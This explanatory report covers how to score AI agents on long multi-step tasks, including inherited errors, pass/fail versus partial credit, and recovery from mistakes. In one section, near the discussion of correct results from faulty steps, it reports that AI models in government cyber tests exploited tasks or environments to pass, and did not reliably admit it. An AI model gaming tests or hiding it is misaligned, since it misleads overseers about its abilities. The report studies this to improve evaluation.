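# Partial credit for multi-step AI tasks when an early error spoils the result

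## What is partial credit, and why is it hard to give after an early mistake?

Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the share of a task that an AI system has done correctly. The usual alternative is a pass/fail score, which is 1 if the final result meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The choice matters most when a task takes dozens or hundreds of actions that depend on one another, because an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. The system may do all the later work competently and still produce a wrong result, which makes it hard to decide how much of the task it has done correctly.

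### Agents, runs and the tests that mark them

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling tools or editing files. To book a flight, an agent might search a timetable, compare fares and send a payment request. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results, in order. Each unit of the trajectory, such as one search or one reply to the user, is a step.

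A sub-task is a part of the task, possibly many steps long, that has its own recognisable result. The hamel.dev developers' guide *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* gives the example of a request to find homes in Berkeley under $1 million and schedule viewings. The agent has to extract the right search terms, retrieve relevant listings, check availability and send calendar invitations. A checkpoint tests whether the agent has reached one of these results. Each checkpoint can pass or fail independently, so a run that does everything except send the invitations passes three out of four.

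Testers can mark an agent's work with a verifier, a program that checks a result by fixed rules. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database, which a program can check. Fixed rules are less help in judging whether an email suits its context. For that, testers use a judge model, a language model that marks another model's work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks for testing agents, uses both verifiers and judge models. It has about 27 checkpoints per task, and judge models account for 11.53% of the total score.

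The arithmetic is simple. *ClawForge* (2026), which tests agents that work through typed commands, reports the share of tasks that pass every required check, and next to it a partial-credit score. For one task that score is a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the mark for check $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that check.

The standard argument for partial credit is about runs that fail late. Anthropic describes a support agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies who the customer is but fails to process the refund, which is clearly better than failing immediately. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates apps through their screens, similarly criticizes pass/fail scoring because an agent that misses only the final step scores no better than one that goes wrong at the start. Partial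 credit is easy to give in these cases because the earlier work is still valid and a marker can count it. After an early mistake, there may be very little valid work to count.

### One wrong word in a sales report

*Agent Evaluation Metric for multi-turn conversations*, a September 2026 post from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, gives the example of a user who wants a sales report and then some refinements to it. The conversation has five turns, each a single reply to the user or call to a tool. In turn 1 the agent correctly asks which region the report should cover. In turn 2 it calls the reporting tool with the right action and region, but passes "profit" as the metric when the user needed "revenue". Turns 3 to 5 build on the resulting figures.

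The post doesn't say what those last three turns contain, so the details here are invented. Quarterly revenue is 100, 120, 110 and 130, and quarterly profit is 10, 9, 14 and 12. Turn 3 asks for the year's total revenue, turn 4 asks which quarter had the highest revenue, and turn 5 asks for a summary of both answers. The agent uses the profit figures by mistake, so it reports a total of 45 instead of 460 and picks the third quarter instead of the fourth. It then summarises these findings faithfully. Both answers are wrong, even though the agent added and compared the figures it used correctly.

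| Turn | Is the result correct? | Does the turn contain a mistake of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 | No | No |
| 5 | No | No |

This run gets a pass/fail score of 0. The share of turns with correct results is 1/5, and the share of turns that add no new mistake is 4/5.

All three numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 0 measures whether the result is usable, and it isn't, because nobody can send out a revenue report full of profit figures. The 1/5 measures how much of the output is right. The 4/5 reflects how often the agent itself erred, which was once in five turns. Under the *ClawForge* formula with equal weights, the gap between 1/5 and 4/5 comes entirely from the marks for turns 3, 4 and 5. Most of the difficulty of giving partial credit after an early mistake is in deciding those three marks.

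Suppose each step in a chain of $n$ steps uses the result of the one before, and the agent makes a single mistake at step $k$ that it never repairs. The share of correct results is then $(k-1)/n$, while the share of steps free of their own mistake is $(n-1)/n$ wherever the mistake falls. In the sales report, the same agent making one mistake would have had a share of correct results of 0 if the mistake came in turn 1, and 4/5 if it came in turn 5. The share of correct results therefore largely measures how early the agent happened to make its mistake.

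That share also fails to distinguish an agent that makes a single mistake in turn 2 and works soundly afterward from one that makes four unrelated mistakes, in turns 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both get 1/5. If each turn is scored only on its own mistakes, the first agent gets 4/5 and the second 1/5. A developer choosing between them would want to know this, but the user with the useless report has no reason to care about the 4/5.

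### What Amazon's metric does with the run

AWS marks each turn as pass or fail and attaches a reason to each failure. For a tool call, the evaluator checks that the agent chose the right tool and action, included all the required parameters, and gave them values with the right meaning. Turn 2 fails the last check, with the reason "inconsistent_parameter_values". Turns 3 to 5 get "prior_action_failed", which AWS reserves for turns that fail only because they used the output of an earlier failed turn. From these reasons, a developer can see that turn 2 is the one to fix and that it caused the other three failures, which a count of four failures would not show.

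The label does not change the headline score, though. That score is the proportion of turns that pass, and a turn labeled "prior_action_failed" has not passed, so the run gets 0.2. The output does not include the 4/5, although anyone can work it out from the count of root causes. AWS treats the rule for combining turns as replaceable. It mentions weighted averages and also a gate, a rule that caps the whole score after one critical failure. A team could write its own rule to count inherited failures differently.

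The output also includes a "test_pass" flag, which is true only when every turn passes. This is stricter than a pass/fail score on the final result. If the agent had noticed the profit figures in turn 3 and rebuilt the report, the user would have a correct report, but the flag would still be false because turn 2 failed.

The post gives the rule for assigning "prior_action_failed", but the attribution code it shows only sorts turns that already carry the label. Assigning the label is the hard part, and tracing errors automatically is a research problem of its own. The way the evaluator compares values may also be unreliable. It scores how similar two values are in meaning and accepts anything above a threshold, so that "NYC" can match "New York City". The sample code sets the threshold at 0.5, which AWS calls a neutral starting point, not a tuned value. But "profit" and "revenue" are also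 close in meaning, so a lenient threshold could let through the mistake that the example is about. AWS does warn that lenient thresholds miss real errors.

The post illustrates a method and reports no test results. AWS labels the sample output as illustrative and uses the sales report instead of internal production numbers. AWS also says that later failures often disappear once a developer fixes the first one, which is plausible, but the post includes no measurements to support it.

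### Root-cause errors and inherited errors

A root-cause error is a mistake that originates in the step where it appears. An inherited error is a wrong result that a step produces only because it used an earlier wrong result. If the step also makes a new mistake, the error is not purely inherited.

In turn 3 of the invented report, an agent that adds the four profit figures correctly gets 45, while one that adds them badly might get 54. The reference answer is 460, so comparing answers with the reference fails both agents equally. To tell them apart, the marker has to work out what turn 3 should have produced from the wrong input. This is the idea behind error carried forward, the rule that credits a later step if it is correct given the earlier wrong value. A step can also match the reference by chance. If profit had happened to peak in the fourth quarter, turn 4 would have matched even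 though it relied on the wrong data.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, spell out a test for this. Their agents analyse real datasets through about 33 successive requests per task, many of which depend on earlier answers. (They call each request a turn, but an agent may take up to 40 steps to answer one, so their turns are closer to sub-tasks.) A wrong answer counts as inherited, or a "cascade error" in their terms, when it meets three conditions:

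- The current request shows no obvious new mistake.
- The agent really did use a wrong earlier result.
- Correcting that earlier result would probably make the current answer right, or close to it.

An error that follows an earlier mistake may be inherited from it or may be new. If an agent correctly ranks a list of candidates that was already wrong, the error is inherited. But if the correct list exists and the agent uses an outdated one, the agent has made a new mistake, which is attributed to the request in which it chose that list.

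Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use a looser rule in *AgentEval*. They draw each run as a graph with arrows from each step to the steps that use its output. A step's failure counts as inherited if any step that feeds it also failed, and as a root cause otherwise. Across 450 test cases from customer service, data analysis and document processing, 63% of step failures counted as inherited.

The two rules give different results for the agent that answered 54. Xu and colleagues count the bad addition as the main error and the inheritance as secondary. The rule in *AgentEval* counts the failed turn 3 as inherited because turn 2 also failed. The 63% may therefore include some steps that would have gone wrong anyway. The figure still shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, because Xu and colleagues used a stricter test and still found that inherited errors were the largest group among the failures specific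 to long tasks.

Strands Agents, the toolkit that Amazon's metric can plug into, divides failures more finely. A primary failure is the original error, a secondary failure is its direct consequence, and a tertiary failure follows from a secondary one. In the invented report, turn 2 is primary, turns 3 and 4 are secondary because they use its figures directly, and the summary in turn 5 is tertiary. The toolkit also has an "unclear" category, which seems wise because you can't always tell from a trajectory which earlier output a step relied on.

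None of these schemes fully settles whether the agent should have noticed the error. Suppose the table returned in turn 2 was labeled "profit". The agent had three more turns in which to spot the problem, and a careful human analyst probably would have. A scorer could count that oversight as a new mistake in turn 3, which would make 4/5 too generous, or could accept turn 3 because it required only a sum and the agent produced one. The choice depends on whether checking earlier work is part of the task, which the scorer has to decide before marking anything.

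### Marking steps and marking sub-tasks

In the sales report each turn is a step, so the 1/5 and the 4/5 are step-level scores. Sub-task scoring gives credit for the intermediate results the agent reached, whatever route it took. An agent arranging the Berkeley viewings could waste ten steps on a broken search filter, recover, and pass all four checkpoints. It would get full marks under sub-task scoring but lower marks under step-level scoring.

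*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another test of agents that operate computers, bases its score for the whole task on marks for individual steps. For every step, a judge model marks which sub-tasks the agent was working on, whether each was feasible at that point, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A sub-task counts as complete if at least one step completed it, and the task score is the percentage of sub-tasks completed. The step marks also show where a run stalled.

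Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. hamel.dev advises measuring success on the whole task first, then looking at individual steps once it is clear which workflows fail most often. Step scores are useful for diagnosis but a poor substitute for checking whether the work got done. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) found this in a customer-support setting. Extra training on example conversations made models better at predicting the next turn when the testers supplied a correct history. But when the models had to continue from their own history, no model of any size was graded as completing a workflow that required tools. The test covered only one company's domain, and it may have rejected some valid solutions because it required exact tool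 calls.

The word "reward" can also cause confusion. *OSWorld 2.0* calls its checkpoint scores "partial rewards", although it uses them to measure agents. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal that changes the model during training, and researchers have also studied scores for intermediate steps as rewards of this kind. Guo and colleagues distinguish the two uses, taking the idea of scoring intermediate steps from the training literature and applying it to assessing an agent's runs. Unlike a measurement, a training reward must also stay reliable while the model learns to maximize it, and designing such rewards is a separate subject.

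## How much does a pass/fail score hide on a long task?

As a simple model, suppose a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Suppose also that it never repairs a mistake, so nothing after its first error counts. Real agents break both assumptions, as the next section explains, but the model makes it easy to see what a pass/fail score leaves out.

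### A chain of twenty steps

The agent passes only if all $n$ steps are right, which has probability $p^n$. For partial credit, count the steps it completes before its first error. It completes at least $k$ steps when the first $k$ are all right, which has probability $p^k$. Adding up these probabilities for every $k$ from 1 to $n$ gives the expected number of completed steps, and dividing by $n$ gives the expected share of the task:

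$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{n\,(1-p)}$$

For a task of 20 steps, the results are as follows.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of full success | Expected steps before the first error | Expected share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4.0 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 12.2 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 18.0 | 90% |

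Of the agents in the first two rows, one typically fails after a single step and the other gets through four, but both have a pass rate close to zero. If a tester runs the better agent ten times, there is an 89% chance that all ten runs fail. The tester would need about 260 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The tester can tell the agents apart much sooner by counting completed steps. With ten runs of each, the expected gap of three steps is about twice the standard error, so the tester would usually notice it.

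Further down the table, the pass rate becomes very sensitive to $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about one percentage point to the pass rate, while raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.96 adds eight. Someone who watched only the pass rate while $p$ rose steadily would see little change for a long time and then a sharp rise.

The surge in the pass rate reflects real progress, though. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.99 makes a fifth as many errors per step, and its user gets more than twice as many usable results. The pass rate hides the improvement that came before the surge.

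A partial score that counts only the steps before the first error can be much lower than the share of steps done correctly. On a 20-step task, an agent with $p = 0.5$ gets half its steps right on average if a marker judges each step only on its own mistakes, but it completes just 5% of the task before its first error. The sales report's scores of 4/5 and 1/5 differ for the same reason. The partial score also depends on the length of the task. On a long task, an agent with $p = 0.8$ completes about four steps on average before its first error, because the expected count can never exceed $p/(1-p) = 4$. Four steps are 20% of a 20-step task and 4% of a 100-step task, so a low partial score may only mean that the task was long.

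### The dispute over sudden abilities

The same arithmetic was central to an earlier dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because of the score researchers chose.

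Their mathematical model is the one above, with tokens in place of steps. A token is a short piece of text, and language models write one token at a time. If a language model gets each token right with probability $p$ and a correct answer needs $L$ tokens, its accuracy is roughly $p^L$. So $p$ can rise smoothly as models get larger while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. They acknowledge that token errors aren't independent and use the formula as an approximation.

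Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exactly correct answers, performance on four- and five-digit answers appeared to jump as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily.

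They also kept the strict score and generated more test questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. Some of the apparent zeros were therefore low accuracies that the original tests had too few questions to detect, which is the same problem as with the 260 runs.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined how often abilities seem to jump suddenly as models grow, using BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of such jumps. In a separate hand-labeled list, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. One was exact string match, which requires every token to be right, and the other gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option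 in a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. The second metric scores a single choice, so all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump even without a chain of steps, when a smoothly rising probability crosses a threshold. The paper also produced jumps deliberately. An image classifier that improved gradually seemed to acquire a new ability when it got credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly.

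The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the replacement metric, token edit distance, for giving high partial credit to useless answers. Its example is the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong by the survey's count, but its answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of the metric as a measure of arithmetic and a serious concern for anyone who counts an agent's correct steps, but it doesn't show that the underlying improvement was sudden.

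Other replies look for jumps that remain when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training, measuring both accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer. Both began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in their random seed split into two groups on an addition task, even under a continuous score. However, that score uses the worst token in each answer, so a single weak token still determines the result. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, which are harder to attribute to any one metric.

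The original argument is compatible with these findings. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues also don't say researchers should abandon strict metrics. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. An all-or-nothing score can by itself make an agent's steady progress look sudden, but a sudden rise in the score doesn't prove that the underlying progress was steady. To find out, a tester needs a record of how far the failed runs got.

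### Two simulated attacks, counted step by step

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has such a record. It built two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for agents to attack, one requiring 32 steps and the other 7. Each step is a milestone that may take many actions to reach, so it is closer to a checkpoint in this report's terms.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them finished either of its two cyber ranges, so a pass/fail score would have been zero for all seven. But on the 32-step range, with runs limited to 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run, with a larger token limit,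 completed 22 steps.

The first complete solves followed in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

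The step counts revealed progress toward a full solve that the pass rate hid. By February 2026, each new generation was getting further, and one run had covered more than two-thirds of the chain. The step counts were much less useful for predicting when a model would finish. A straight line through the averages of 1.7 and 9.8 steps would not reach 32 for another four years, but the first solve came about two months later.

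The token limit is part of the explanation. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller limit was starting too low. An AI model can also finish once without averaging 32 steps. And the simple model predicts that progress will accelerate, because the same gain in $p$ adds more completed steps when $p$ is already high.

The simple model can also be checked against these results. Here $p$ is the chance that an agent gets past a step, including any retries, before its budget runs out. Each average implies a value of $p$, and $p^{32}$ is the predicted solve rate. Another case is the Chinese model Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested in July 2026. According to CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. TechInformed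 reported that Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Solve rate the simple model predicts | Actual solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

All three models finished less often than predicted. The simple model predicts about nine solves across the 30 runs, but there were four. The sample is small, but one would expect this shortfall if the later steps were harder than the earlier ones.

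The best early run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, so the run had completed only 43% of the work, if human time is a fair measure of work. Since the route is largely sequential, that works out at an average of roughly 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

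The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. In April, AISI put the same 32-step range at 20 hours, and TechInformed also gives that figure for the July test. If the extra six hours all belong to the last ten steps, the best early run covered only 30% of the work. If they are spread evenly, it still covered 43%. A score weighted by human time could therefore change by almost a third without any change in what the agent did, while the step count would stay the same.

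### What the step counts missed

Forecasting from partial progress is harder on the 7-step range. In AISI's comparison of the seven models, the most recent ones averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in April, but the later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

Under the simple model, an average of 1.3 steps out of 7 implies $p \approx 0.57$ and a solve rate of 2%. A solve rate of 30% requires $p \approx 0.84$. There was no sign in the early averages that such an improvement was a few months away.

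A difficult step near the start could produce this pattern. Imagine that the second of seven steps is very hard and the other six are trivial. An agent that gets past it 5% of the time averages 1.3 steps, and one that gets past it 30% of the time solves the range in 30% of its runs. A tester wouldn't see agents improve gradually through steps 3, 4 and 5. The real range didn't fit this example exactly, since some early runs did reach the third step. But AISI says that in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, and that its failure therefore didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking the industrial systems the range was built to test. A tester can't tell from a low step count alone whether an agent lacks most of the necessary skills or just one that it needs early.

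AISI published no step counts for its newest range, so the results don't show how far the failed runs got. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network in which the designers had planted no route for the agent to find. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it without their usual cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the range was somewhat easier than planned.

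Those scores don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Pass rate also doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, which both scored 100%, although Thesis9 reports that the newer one cost much less per solve. Partial credit would not have been easy to award here, because the range had no planted route whose steps the designers could list in advance. They would have had to find milestones that every successful attack must pass.

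### Correct results from faulty steps

Pass/fail scoring can also overrate an agent. A run that contains a serious mistake but still ends with the correct answer scores 1, which hides the mistake.

An agent that makes a mistake can still pass by luck, and how often it does depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a 20-step task ends in a choice between four options, and an agent that has made a mistake picks one at random. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.8$, it gets all 20 right only 1.2% of the time but gives the right answer 26% of the time, so about 96% of its passes are lucky. With $p = 0.95$, it passes 52% of the time, and 31% of those passes are lucky. Pass/fail scoring therefore overstates the ability of weak agents most on tasks like this, whereas they get no credit after a mistake if the answer can't be guessed.

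In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues measured how often correct answers to school mathematics problems came with faulty reasoning. Under the best earlier method, 14.0% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained faulty reasoning. Training that took account of the reasoning steps reduced this to 3.4%. Training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers, so a test that checked only answers would have missed most of the difference.

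Agents rarely finish a long task by guessing, since a lucky guess won't put the right reservation in a database. But they can reach the required result in a way the test was meant to rule out. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for this behaviour attempted it during cyber tests. AISI calls it cheating and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has actually exploited the task or its environment. The models did not reliably admit to it when asked. The Decoder reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Some of those runs may have failed anyway, so the share of undeserved passes could be lower.

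Checkpoints reveal a shortcut only if they test something it skips. An agent that jumps straight to the end of a chain misses the middle checkpoints, which gives the tester a reason to read the trajectory. An agent that finds a legitimate shorter route will miss them too, so the tester has to read the trajectory before deducting marks.

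## Does an early error always ruin the steps after it?

An early error does not always ruin the steps after it. Real agents break both assumptions of the $p^n$ model. One mistake can make others more likely, so some runs go worse than the model predicts. But agents also repair many of their mistakes, or reach the right result in spite of them.

### Two ways an error spreads

First, an early error can give a later step the wrong inputs and so cause an inherited error, as when turn 3 of the sales report added up the wrong figures.

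Second, early errors may also affect later steps that don't use the wrong figures. A language model chooses its next action by reading the record of the run so far, including its own earlier outputs, and it may become less accurate when that record is full of mistakes. Suppose the user asks in turn 6 for a list of regional offices. The answer doesn't depend on the profit figures, so a mistake in the list is a root-cause error, even though the agent might have been less likely to make it after five turns without errors.

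Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gives a clear example of the first way. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed records one at a time and wrote down how many it had processed. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own entries so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later, because the model kept adding 1 to the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

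### Errors planted in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies the second way using a long task that requires only execution, the work of carrying out a plan. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the words supply the plan.

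They mark a turn as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. For example, if the total is 60 when it should be 50, and the next word is worth 5, then 65 counts as correct. This excludes errors carried over from earlier turns, so any remaining fall in accuracy must have another cause.

Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

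The length of the record could explain the drop in accuracy, since models often get worse as they have more text to read. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, which length cannot explain. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

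Larger models mostly overcame the problem of length. After a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a history full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

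Extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than to continue the text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the record. The result covers only one family of thinking models on an artificial task, so it may not hold for every agent that uses thinking.

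Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks used up the space available for text. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but a running sum is unusually suited to this because the model needs only the latest total.

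### Is the same thing happening in realistic tasks?

Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated failures from three tests of agents for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). They warn that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective. The estimates also lack a comparison with runs whose history contains no errors, so an agent may have repeated a bad search because it could not find a better one, not because its earlier mistakes influenced it.

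Larger samples show the same clustering of errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and science. Where they had labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for a coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

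These figures don't show how much of the clustering comes from errors spreading. Suppose an agent gets 60% of the steps wrong on one task in ten, because that task is very hard, and 1% wrong on the others, and that all steps are independent. In the pooled runs, a step is wrong 52% of the time after a wrong step and 3.5% of the time after a right one, a ratio of 15 even though no errors spread. Real tasks surely combine spreading errors with differences in difficulty, which is why experiments with planted errors are useful.

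*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) identifies one way an early error may affect later steps in agents built on small models. When a tool call fails, the record usually keeps the exact text of the call next to the error message, which makes the model more likely to repeat the call. Replacing the call's text with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting a mistake from an agent's record does not undo any change the mistake made to a database or file. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next few values the new model got right.

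With the record unedited, the score was 50%. Rewriting the record to show that the agent had saved the correct value, while the environment still held the wrong one, lowered the score to 44%. Keeping the mistake in the record and adding a note that named it and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Part of that gain comes from giving the model the answer. The drop to 44% is more informative, because the rewritten record also contained the correct value. A visible mistake may mislead a model, but it can also give the model the evidence it needs to repair the damage.

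### What models do with a planted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a model gets past an error in its own reasoning. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in several steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In one of their examples, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the altered step says that she buys 7 and has 12. The model can then do one of three things:

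- It can bypass the error, going on to use 8 apples without comment.
- It can correct the error, pointing out that the problem says 3 and not 7.
- It can carry the error forward and answer 12.

Of 21,238 continuations, 45.3% bypassed the error, 26.9% corrected it and 27.8% carried it forward. These percentages varied greatly across the three question sets.

| Questions | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried forward |
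|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu first labeled the continuations with keyword rules, such as treating "wait" as a sign of correction, then used a judge model when the rules proved unreliable. The label "carried forward" is fairly reliable because it requires a wrong final answer. Two people labeled a sample of 500 continuations. They always agreed on whether a continuation belonged in that group, and their labels matched the published one in 96.2% of cases.

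The distinction between bypassing and correcting is much less reliable. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labeled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judge's instructions. The two people also classified 86 of 119 supposed corrections as bypasses, so the 26.9% figure is probably too high. It would be hard for a scorer to use labels like these to reward agents for noticing their mistakes.

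The share of errors carried forward was higher in harder subjects. Across MMLU subjects it ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model normally got 93% of questions right, to 53.7% in global facts. The global facts figure comes from only 54 continuations, but college mathematics was close behind at 52.2%. Models also carried forward early errors more often than late ones, at 33.5% for errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% for those planted three-quarters of the way through. Early errors leave more steps that can go wrong, but Jia and Mu found that this explained only part of the difference.

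A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning carried forward fewer errors on BIG-Bench Hard (16.8%) and very few on MMLU (2.7%), although the sample was smaller and filtered differently. This fits the finding that thinking protects against self-conditioning. Size also seems to help. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors in the mathematical reasoning of 13 models and found that small ones lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost much less.

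These rates don't transfer directly to agents. Jia and Mu used only questions that the model could already answer, which probably makes recovery look easier. When the model bypasses an altered step, it often never needed that step. An agent that has fetched the wrong sales figures can't get the right total by ignoring the mistake, because it has to fetch the right figures first.

### How often agents recover unaided

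*The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), concludes that models do not reliably correct their reasoning using only their own judgment, and that they do better when they can check it against something external. It also describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest corrected only 16.7%. One explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to find.

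The stronger model was still more accurate overall. With accuracies of 66% and 94%, the two models would make 34 and 6 errors per hundred questions. Corrections would leave them with about 25 and 5, provided they didn't change any right answers to wrong ones.

Agents can usually check their work against something external, such as an error message or a screen that fails to change. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 naturally occurring errors by agents working on computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. The rate was 54.8% on desktop computer tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but different models did the two sets, so the type of task may not explain the gap. Recovery typically took two or three steps, although one took 78. In 172 cases, the agent recovered without any visible sign that it had noticed the error.

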